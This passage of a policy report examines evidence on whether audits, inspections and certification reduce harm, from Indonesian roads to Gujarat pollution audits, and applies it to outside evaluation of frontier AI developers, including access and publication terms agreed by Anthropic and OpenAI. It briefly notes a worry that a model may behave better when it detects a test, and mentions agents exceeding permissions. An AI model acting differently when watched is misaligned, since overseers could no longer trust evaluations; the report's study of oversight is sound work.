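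The auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly procedural faults, such as a ledger that broke the rules (50%) or a purchase without proper tenders (38%), and seldom proof of theft, as Power might have predicted. Still, villages whose administration the auditors scored one standard deviation higher had 5.5 points less money missing, while the auditors' scores for the physical quality of the road had no detectable link with missing money. This suggests that checking records can work when the records are closely tied to the harm. For example, if a village has no receipt for its cement, there is a fair chance that it never bought the cement.

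Even when an audit was certain, almost 20% of the money was still missing. One likely reason is that village officials were rarely prosecuted. They had more to fear from voters than from the courts, and the audits had their largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. Olken estimates that missing spending in those villages would fall to about 6%.

Some of the misconduct may also have shifted to hiring, which the auditors didn't check. In audited villages, relatives of local officials were eight percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road. The increase was 14 points for relatives of the project's head, and only 30% of all households had such work. Olken suspects that officials were replacing theft with favours, but acknowledges that relatives may simply have been more reliable workers. A frontier developer could similarly take great care over the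 models its auditor examines and less over an internal version that the audit contract excludes.

### When an audit replaces other checks

Olken also tested whether villagers could do the checking. Village heads normally control who comes to the meetings where officials account for the money, since people consider it rude to attend without an invitation. In some villages the researchers handed out 300 or 500 invitations, which raised attendance by about 40%. As a result, villagers protected their own wages better, but the total amount of missing money hardly changed.

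Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalyzed the same data, separating villages that were certain to be audited from those that were not. Greater participation by villagers substantially reduced missing spending in villages that were not certain to be audited, but the effect disappeared in those that were. Their explanation is that people stop monitoring when they believe a credible auditor will do it.

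Sceptics warn that an audit can do harm if people give up their own checks. In these villages the audits still reduced theft on average, so the strongest form of that warning didn't come true. But an audit probably added less where villagers were already watching. This comparison splits one experiment into smaller groups, which makes chance findings more likely. The villagers were also checking on their neighbours, whereas a hospital that buys an AI model has far less information to judge by.

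### Safety inspections at work

Safety inspectors in California choose some workplaces in high-injury industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that inspectors hadn't chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.1% to 17.7%. The cost of injuries fell by 26%, though the interval is very wide (8.3% to 51.3%). The inspected firms did not shed jobs, lose sales or close more often.

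The study's design is slightly weaker than its title suggests. The researchers didn't have the list from which inspectors had drawn their sample, so they built the comparison group from firms in the same industry and region. For that reason the US Department of Labor, in a review with the same title as the study, classes the study as non-experimental and rates its evidence as moderate. The department still thinks inspections caused at least part of the improvement, because injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections.

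The same three researchers later obtained records of a real lottery that the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had used to choose which workplaces to inspect among those with two to four times the average injury rate. The sample contained 13,251 workplaces. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research, reports in its summary, *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, that being on a year's inspection list cut serious injuries by 3% over that year and the next three. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time, so the foundation calls the result "highly suggestive" but not yet strong.

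For the workplaces that inspectors actually visited, the effect was 4%, or 0.8 fewer serious injuries per inspection. The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a larger effect, 2.4 fewer injuries, or 9%, over five years. The two estimates cover different periods. They probably also differ in how they account for inspections in the comparison group, where inspectors visited 24% of workplaces within the next three years. At about $3,400 per inspection, the estimates imply that OSHA spent roughly $4,250 or $1,400 per serious injury avoided, and either looks like good value.

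Johnson and colleagues also calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the sites where inspections were likely to prevent the most. Their method uses years of injury records from thousands of sites. Someone deciding which of a frontier developer's safeguards most needs an audit has no such records and would have to rely on expert judgement.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

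In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the following years the American public came to distrust the whole chemical industry, and few people distinguished one company from another. The industry's trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a program that all its members had to adopt.

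The programme resembled a safety framework in several ways. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets. The pollution code asked for "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much, and *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) observes that a company could meet it by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. No outside party had to verify the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

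King and Lenox tested whether members nevertheless became cleaner faster than other chemical companies. They used the emissions that 3,606 plants reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996, and gave more weight to more toxic chemicals. A big plant emits more than a small one, and some products are dirtier to make than others. They therefore estimated the emissions they would expect from a plant of a given size in a given line of business, and scored each plant as

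relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions.

Members started out dirtier than comparable companies by this measure and then improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but few companies joined or left during the period, so that comparison rested on little data. King and Lenox cautiously conclude that the programme did not speed up its members' progress, and they are less sure that it slowed them down.

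The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the same years. Members could therefore have pointed to a large, real improvement, which an observer who didn't look at non-members might have credited to Responsible Care. More recently, the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have reduced hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017 and that nearly 1,200 of their facilities undergo third-party audits. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the audits contributed to that reduction.

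King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have failed because it worked as a smoke screen. Companies that would otherwise have responded to public pressure in visibly different ways all adopted the same codes, which made a careless company harder to pick out. Membership also gave a company something to point to after an accident. This is similar to the worry about certificates and blame, although this programme had no auditor.

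The study's main weakness is that it measured emissions, which were only part of what the codes covered. King and Lenox chose emissions partly because serious accidents are too rare to reveal much about a company. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than nonmembers, which would have made them look dirtier by comparison than they were.

### What happened when outside checks became compulsory

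In 2005 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, began requiring its members to be certified by an independent auditor. Two later studies use this change to estimate the added effect of the auditors.

Both compare the change at members' plants with the change at other plants over the same period. Suppose average emissions fell from 100 tonnes to 80 at members' plants after certification began, and from 70 to 50 at the rest. The estimated effect of certification is

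(80 − 100) − (50 − 70) = 0,

because emissions fell by 20 tonnes in both groups. The method assumes that without certification the two groups would have changed by the same amount.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) found that certification had no statistically detectable average effect on emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, also found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. The accident result is weaker evidence because accidents are rare, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

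These are probably the most uncomfortable findings for advocates of audits, because the auditors were independent and every member had to use one. What the auditors checked may explain the results. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in an early draft of the emissions study, explain that certification required a company to have a management system for setting and reviewing its environmental goals, but did not require any particular level of emissions. A company could have an excellent system and modest goals, much as a developer could comply perfectly with a weak framework.

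Another possible explanation is that auditors were checking things that companies already had to do. By 2002, government regulation covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988. Frontier developers face far less regulation, so an auditor would have more room to change their conduct.

Some certified management systems have a better record. Responsible Care modelled its certificate on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Vidovic and colleagues report that the two most systematic comparisons found larger cuts in pollution at plants certified to ISO 14001 than at plants without that certification. However, companies chose whether to seek certification, and those already planning to cut pollution may have been more likely to seek it.

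### Hospitals and financial auditors

American hospitals can choose accreditation by an independent body or review by a state agency. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) studied 4,400 hospitals, 3,337 of them accredited. *Patient Outcomes No Better For Joint Commission–Accredited Hospitals Than Peers* (Commins, 2018) reports that patients at accredited hospitals were no less likely to die, and only slightly less likely to return to hospital within 30 days. Patients at hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor, did no better than those at hospitals accredited by lesser-known bodies.

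This was an observational study, so differences in patients' health or hospitals' wealth could have distorted the comparison. More importantly, every hospital in both groups was reviewed. The results suggest that private accreditors and state agencies achieve about the same, but they can't show whether hospitals would be more dangerous without any review.

Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, defends accreditation by arguing that researchers should measure what it aims to improve. In his tally of earlier research, a large majority of studies favour accreditation, while 22 are neutral, nine are mixed and only four are negative. He has a point about measurement, as no accreditor can affect everything that kills patients. But the argument could also be used to defend a weak scheme. AHRQ (2018), the US government's agency for research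 on healthcare quality, notes in a summary of the Lam study that Joint Commission hospitals had done better on measures of the quality of care. If hospitals improve on their accreditor's measures while their patients die at the same rate, sceptics will say they expected this.

Financial auditors are a useful case because they are themselves inspected. Zhang and Gunny, in *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, examined the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's reports on auditors that it inspects every three years. When the Board found serious deficiencies at an auditor, that auditor's clients were more likely to have to correct their accounts later. An earlier version of the paper found no such link for the opinions that accounting firms gave on one another when the industry regulated itself. Apparently the government inspectors could tell good auditors from bad ones, while the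 auditors' peers either couldn't or didn't say so. This is evidence that the Board's reports were informative, but it doesn't establish that inspection made any auditor better.

Large accounting firms also inspect their own work, and their staff can often predict which audits the inspectors will pick. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, found that teams put more effort into the audits their firm later inspected, and that the extra effort made a favourable rating more likely. The clients' accounts improved somewhat in the inspection year. So the prospect of inspection changed conduct, as in Indonesia, but it also made the inspected audits look better than the firm's ordinary work. An annual compliance review at a frontier developer would be at least as predictable, and a reviewer who samples only the month before the visit may learn little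 about the rest of the year.

### Who checked what, and with what sanction

| Case | What the checker examined | Who checked | What could follow a bad finding | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian roads (Olken) | Accounts and construction | State auditors | Public exposure; prosecution, though rarely | Missing spending down about 8 points from 27.7% |
| California workplaces (Levine and colleagues) | Workplace safety | State inspectors | Enforcement by the regulator | Injuries down 9.4% |
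| High-injury US workplaces (Johnson and colleagues) | Workplace safety | Federal inspectors | Enforcement by the regulator | Serious injuries down 9% over five years |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s (King and Lenox) | Progress on management practices | The company itself | Expulsion in theory, never used | Members improved no faster than others |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Management systems | Private auditors | Loss of certificate and membership | No detectable effect on emissions or accidents |
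| Hospital accreditation (Lam and colleagues) | The accreditor's standards | Private accreditors | Loss of accreditation | Deaths no lower than under state review |
| Accounting firms' own inspections (Aobdia and Petacchi) | Individual audits | The firm itself | A poor internal rating | More effort on the inspected audits |

Conduct improved most clearly where government inspectors examined something closely tied to the harm and could penalize or publicly embarrass those they inspected. Private audits of management systems had the smallest measured effects. This pattern might suggest that AI audits should be public, focus on results and carry penalties.

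The table can't quite support that, because these features occur together. None of its studies covers private auditors with a safety inspector's powers, or government officials who checked only management systems. The hospital evidence comes closest to a direct comparison of private and public reviewers, and who did the reviewing made little difference. In Indonesia, theft fell even though the auditors spent much of their time on paperwork.

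The case for sanctions is somewhat better. In one experiment, the same auditors doing the same work had more effect on village heads who would soon face an election. King and Lenox also contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up to police themselves. They cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who judged the Institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The Institute could pass its findings to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". It did so twice, and one of those times the Commission ordered a plant to shut down. That case suggests private checking can work well if a public body with real power backs it, though one admired example is weak evidence.

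### How much of this applies to frontier AI

The most obvious difference between frontier AI and roads or factories is that the worst harms from AI are much rarer. Workplace injuries are common enough for a 9% fall to show up in the records. Suppose that ten AI developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, and that audits either halve this risk or do nothing. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, if audits work, and 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, if they don't. Someone who initially thought both possibilities equally likely would, after a decade without a catastrophe, be only about 62% confident that the audits had helped.

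Researchers would therefore have to measure something more frequent, as King and Lenox did in using emissions instead of accidents. They might count how many attacks get past a weapons filter, or how often AI agents exceed their permissions. But nobody has agreed which of these measures, if any, predicts a catastrophe. A developer that monitors its agents closely will also record more violations than one that barely looks, the same flaw King and Lenox suspected in their emissions data.

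The small number of frontier developers also makes it hard to test whether audits work. Suppose a government randomly chose six of twelve developers to audit. If all six then fixed a known weakness, and only three of the other six did, a result at least that favourable would still occur about 9% of the time if audits had no effect. Having few companies may help in other ways. King and Lenox list it among the reasons for the nuclear industry's success, because a handful of companies can watch one another closely. They also list weak competition, but frontier developers compete fiercely.

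Any benefit from a single audit of a frontier developer is also likely to fade much sooner than the benefit of a factory inspection. A village road stays as the auditor found it, and a guard that a factory fits after an inspection may protect workers for years. Responsible Care certificates last three years, and in that time a frontier developer would release many models and probably revise its framework more than once.

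A version of Olken's experiment may still be possible inside the companies. Although there are few developers, each has many safeguards. A regulator could randomly choose which ones an auditor will examine, announce the choice some months ahead, and then have a separate team attack all the safeguards, including those not chosen. If the chosen safeguards held up better, the threat of an audit would have affected the safeguards themselves, not just the paperwork. The team would also need to check that the other safeguards hadn't become weaker since the announcement, because the developer might simply have moved engineers from them to the ones due for audit.

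## Who chooses and pays the auditor

None of these studies varied who hired the auditor. Under the client-pays model, the audited organisation chooses and pays its own auditor, and critics such as Scholl expect that auditor to be lenient. The best test of this claim comes from factories in Gujarat, India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed how some of the factories got their auditors, then measured the pollution again to see which auditors had told the truth.

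### How Gujarat's factories hired their auditors

Gujarat's High Court introduced environmental audits in 1996 because government inspections had apparently failed to enforce pollution limits. Every year, each plant covered by the rules had to hire a certified auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's water and air, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

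The rules looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while taking all the measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably inventing some of the readings. The regulator didn't trust the reports and barely reviewed them.

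The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half, picked at random, went on hiring auditors as before. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
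4. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, engineers also rechecked some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. The auditors had reported, for example, that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for dust and soot from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors' readings for 73% of plants were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Only 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range.

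The table gives approximate figures for all pollutants, calculated from the study's estimates. The last row assumes that auditors never reported a violation where there was none.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | After the four changes |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to the engineers | 44% | 39% |
| Readings over the limit, according to the auditors | 16% | 33% |
| Chance that a passing reading was false | 34% | 8% |

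Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants where the researchers had changed the terms. The changes therefore altered how auditors behaved, and didn't just attract more honest firms.

Plants with assigned auditors also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

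Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator penalized plants. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it more than tenfold. Honest reports seem to have changed plants' conduct mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

### Why nobody knows which change worked

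The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Testing every combination of the four changes would have meant dividing the plants into 16 groups of about 30, which would have been too small to give clear answers.

Duflo and colleagues also expected some of the changes to achieve little on their own. If a central fund pays the auditor but the plant still chooses it, the plant can look for a lenient one. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. If the fee is raised but no one rechecks the work, the auditor might just keep the extra money.

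Rechecks also deter false reports less when the developer can dismiss the auditor. Suppose an audit firm earns $1 million a year from an AI developer and expects to keep the contract for four more years unless it writes a critical report. Writing that report would cost the firm $4 million. If a false report has a 20% chance of being exposed, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million to outweigh that loss. If a regulator assigns the auditor and the developer can't dismiss it, the firm loses no business by being honest, so a much smaller penalty would be enough.

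There is some evidence about the separate changes, but it doesn't come from random assignment. Reported pollution had been falling at plants with assigned auditors, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when those auditors began to be paid for accuracy. Something else could have changed at the same time, though plants that hired their own auditors showed no such jump. Auditors whose work had recently been rechecked at one plant also reported more accurately at plants where they hadn't expected rechecks.

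The experiment is strong evidence that client-paid auditors can be badly biased and that different terms can make the same auditors more honest. It is much weaker evidence that changing only who pays would work. An AI developer that paid into a neutral fund but still picked its own auditor would copy one part of the Gujarat reform and leave out the parts that stopped plants from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

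### Factory audits and credit ratings

Audits of working conditions suggest that auditors' findings depend on their training and familiarity with the client, as well as on who pays them. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits that one large firm carried out at almost 6,000 suppliers to multinational companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when someone on the team had audited that supplier before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

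Short and colleagues worked from the auditors' own reports, so a low count of violations could mean a lenient auditor or a good factory. Suppliers with little to hide may be more willing to pay for an audit. But their results fit those from Gujarat, where the engineers' measurements showed which explanation was right. Their results also suggest that a well-paid, independent auditor could still miss problems through inexperience or by looking in the same places as last year.

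Critics of AI audits most readily cite the example of credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into packages and paid an agency to rate how safe each package was. According to Scholl, if one agency's staff doubted that a package deserved the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor.

Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite make it less likely that the rating agencies' errors were all honest mistakes about complicated products. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one agency, one close to the business of selling ratings and one that monitored ratings afterwards. The monitoring team's judgements were more accurate, and the size of the gap between the teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed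 more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Despite this history, as of 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. The American reforms after Enron restricted the other services auditors could sell to clients, but companies still chose and paid their own auditors.

### Who pays for outside checks of AI developers

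Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let in embedded evaluators, but left open how to fund them. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asked, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" So far, who pays depends on the evaluator.

METR relies mainly on donors. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies, so OpenAI presumably paid it nothing for the report on the Hugging Face breach. It also refuses donations from frontier developers' employees, which AVERI has accepted. However, METR uses a lot of free computing from the developers it assesses. It has acknowledged that this and its access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them, according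 to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies also run a joint business group, announced in December 2025, that promotes Anthropic's products to other businesses. When NPR asked about the arrangement, Accenture pointed to press releases that didn't mention the possible conflict of interest.

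An audit firm in this position could lose more than the audit fee by writing a critical report. Short and colleagues cite research in which auditors were more lenient when they had lucrative chances to sell the client other services. Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic has several features associated with bias elsewhere, though nobody has shown that Accenture's judgement is biased. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued against embedding anyone who has other major business dealings with the developer. Tom's Guide says the joint business group deserves attention for this reason. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* raises a similar concern about companies that run private tests of AI models while doing other business with the models' developers.

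OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models and will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. In its announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's assessment, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

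Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer. But if Goodfire writes mainly for the people whose work it examines, it is more like a consultant than an auditor. A hospital deciding whether to rely on OpenAI's safeguards would learn only what Goodfire chose, and was free, to publish.

OpenAI also often approves each member of an assessor's team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) OpenAI helps to decide what is assessed, too, because it chooses the assessors and agrees their tasks. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which a compliance review would check.

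### Too few people to do the work

Even a regulator with plenty of money would struggle to find auditors. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR had about 35 employees when its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said its main limit was talent rather than funding. It was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. The $71 million METR later announced is about $2 million for each of those employees.

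In October 2026, six METR researchers began work inside Anthropic with employee-level access. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Krell sells security services, so he has some interest in calling for larger teams, but six people would clearly leave a lot unexamined.

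AI developers compete with auditors for the same people. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* describes a run of economists and philosophers leaving universities for AI companies, some for the money and some because they can't study the most advanced systems from outside. An evaluator who hopes to join an AI company has a reason not to offend it, whoever pays her now.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that a proposed US law, the FRONTIER Act, would ease the shortage of evaluators by creating a market for independent verification, which would draw engineers and auditors into the field. That might work over several years, but one precaution under discussion could make the shortage worse in the meantime. Developers worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports talk of barring an evaluator embedded at one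 developer from working at another at the same time. Each developer would then need its own team, and an evaluator allowed only one client at a time would have more to lose by annoying it.

### Other ways to choose and pay

Each of the main alternatives removes a different source of bias.

| Arrangement | Bias it removes | Problem it creates or leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator assigns auditors | Developers can't shop for a lenient auditor | The regulator needs several competent auditors to choose from |
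| Developers pay a levy into a common fund | One unhappy client can't withhold the auditor's fee | A few large developers supply most of the money and could lobby together to cut it |
| Philanthropists pay | The auditor earns nothing from the developer | Donors can lose interest, and the developer still decides whom to let in |
| Developers must change auditor every few years | The auditor can't hope for an endless contract | New auditors know less about the company |
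| Government inspectors do the work | Inspectors have no clients to win or keep | Governments must recruit against private salaries, and inspectors may face political pressure |

Assigning auditors to companies has the best evidence, but it was tested only as part of the Gujarat package. That experiment could also choose from dozens of certified audit firms. If only three teams can audit a frontier developer, and all three already work with most of the developers, assigning them by lottery would change little. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as it would at an AI company.

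A levy would determine who pays the auditor but not who chooses it, so it would probably need to be combined with assigning auditors to companies. The Gujarat experiment provides no direct evidence about levies, because the researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves. It didn't test whether the plants would have paid a levy or tried to keep the fund short of money.

Philanthropy can at least start quickly, but it can leave an organisation dependent on one donor. For example, Epoch AI is a non-profit that tracks AI progress, and its *Funders* lists a single gift of $22.7 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026. An organisation that depends on one donor may be independent of the developers and still avoid work that the donor dislikes. Donors also have no duty to keep paying for routine checks such as annual compliance reviews.

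Mandatory rotation seems less effective than its popularity suggests. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years at a plant before the experiment, yet about a third of passing readings were false. An auditor who must leave after three years can still want a reputation for leniency, because it helps win work from other plants. Short and colleagues' results suggest a cheaper version, in which the audit firm stays but sends different people. Even this would be hard for an organisation with a few dozen staff, and replacing experienced auditors with inexperienced ones could cancel the benefit.

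Gujarat's court turned to private auditors because it thought public inspectors had failed, but the workplace inspectors that Levine, Toffel and Johnson studied did reduce injuries. Government employment alone evidently doesn't guarantee a good inspection. For frontier AI, the most likely obstacle to using government inspectors is pay, since few governments could match a salary of $503,000. A government could instead hire fewer experts to assign private auditors and recheck a sample of their work, roughly as the researchers and the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

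Of these payment reforms, only public inspectors with a legal right of entry would end an evaluator's dependence on developers for access. METR can refuse a developer's money, but it can't examine an unreleased model without the developer's permission. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a non-profit, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". In Gujarat, a plant that submitted no audit risked closure, at least in theory, whereas an AI developer that dislikes an evaluator's criticism can usually invite a different evaluator.

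Evaluators and developers also often know each other. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR, and careers like hers are hard to avoid in a field where the developers trained many of the experts. Evaluators with this background know where to look for problems, but they may share the developers' assumptions or hesitate to embarrass old friends. Some psychologists doubt that auditors can stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client. The Gujarat results are mildly encouraging, because the same audit firms became more honest when the terms of their work changed.

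Rechecks by people independent of both the developer and the auditor might help most. A regulator could ask a security firm or a university team to repeat a random fifth of an auditor's checks, using preserved copies of the same model and logs. The reviewers could confirm whether the weapons filter was running on a given day almost as objectively as an engineer can measure smoke. They would find it harder to recheck a judgement that the remaining risk was low, because two honest experts might disagree about it.

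## What auditors may see and publish

Auditors can vouch only for evidence the developer lets them see, and a second team can recheck their work only if the developer lets it see the logs. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside evaluators work inside the company, but on very different terms.

### What a sample can show

Suppose staff at the imagined developer make 100,000 decisions a year about conversations that the weapons filter flagged, and 2% of these decisions breach the framework. The auditor has time to read only a few. If she draws 50 at random, the chance that all of them comply is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so she has about a 64% chance of finding at least one breach. With a random sample of 150, that chance rises to about 95%.

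Neither figure is valid if the developer picks the sample. A manager who wants a clean report can choose 150 decisions that he knows are fine. He could also bias the sample unintentionally by handing over cases from the best-organised team because its records are the easiest to export.

Excluding part of the company from the audit can do similar damage. Suppose one large customer accounts for a fifth of the decisions and three-quarters of the breaches, and the contract excludes that customer's decisions. Only 0.625% of the remaining decisions are breaches, so a random sample of 150 has about a 61% chance of including at least one.

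Even a properly random sample can miss a lot. An auditor who finds no breach in 150 decisions out of 100,000 can be about 95% confident that the breach rate is below 2%, but there could still be almost 2,000 breaches. If the only decision that matters is the one about a man planning an attack, her sample has a 0.15% chance of including it. She is more likely to find it by following a lead, such as an engineer's complaint about the filter in an internal message. Auditors therefore have good reason to want to talk to staff and read their messages, as well as to have bigger samples.

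Tests of models have a similar problem. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company before its release, and the danger depends partly on whether the company monitors every use of it.

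METR worries that Claude Opus 4.6 might behave better when it detects a test, which is another reason to look beyond test results. Apollo Research (2026) shares this worry about AI models and wants evaluators to have deeper access, including to a model's internal workings. Apollo is itself an evaluator and would benefit from that access.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", matching a pledge by Anthropic. The phrase has no fixed meaning, since even employees of a large company don't see everything. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that commits them to working with independent auditors or evaluators.

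The table compares the terms that followed with those METR had asked for. A dash means the published accounts described here don't give the term.

| Arrangement | Systems and records seen | Staff interviews | Duration | Redactions | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | What a narrow investigation needs | – | – | – | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic, middle tier | More than in the lowest tier | – | – | Anthropic can require them; evaluators can dispute them publicly | No approval needed |
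| Anthropic, top tier (METR, six people) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | – | Narrowly defined; METR can dispute them publicly | Anthropic has no veto |
| OpenAI and Apollo (six people) | Selected models, training data and records, monitoring systems | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Four months | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports, with limits on what staff said |
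| OpenAI and METR | Model versions, test records and monitoring records from one large training run | – | – | Confidential information | After redaction |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Selected models, OpenAI's alignment tests and results, safety case documents | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Six weeks | Confidential information | After redaction, and nothing on internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Model internals during training | – | – | Confidential information | Some findings; mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
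| METR's October proposals | Code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee on similar work would have | Private | – | Evaluators disclose them | Timely |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access on 15 October. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops and office space. Anthropic wants its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

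METR may publish findings about Anthropic's practices as well as its models, so it could report a breach of Anthropic's own framework. Anthropic has also given up the veto it had over METR's earlier reviews in 2026, apparently after some persuasion. Reuters had reported that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open, according to CNA.

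Anthropic's other evaluators have far weaker rights. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic could therefore block an unfavourable review of its evidence on one of the worst dangers its policy covers. The company says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review.

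A veto also makes favourable reviews less informative. Suppose ten evaluators review a developer's risk reports and three write critical reviews, but the developer blocks two of them. The public then sees seven favourable reviews and one critical review. A reader who knows about the veto still can't tell how many reviews are missing.

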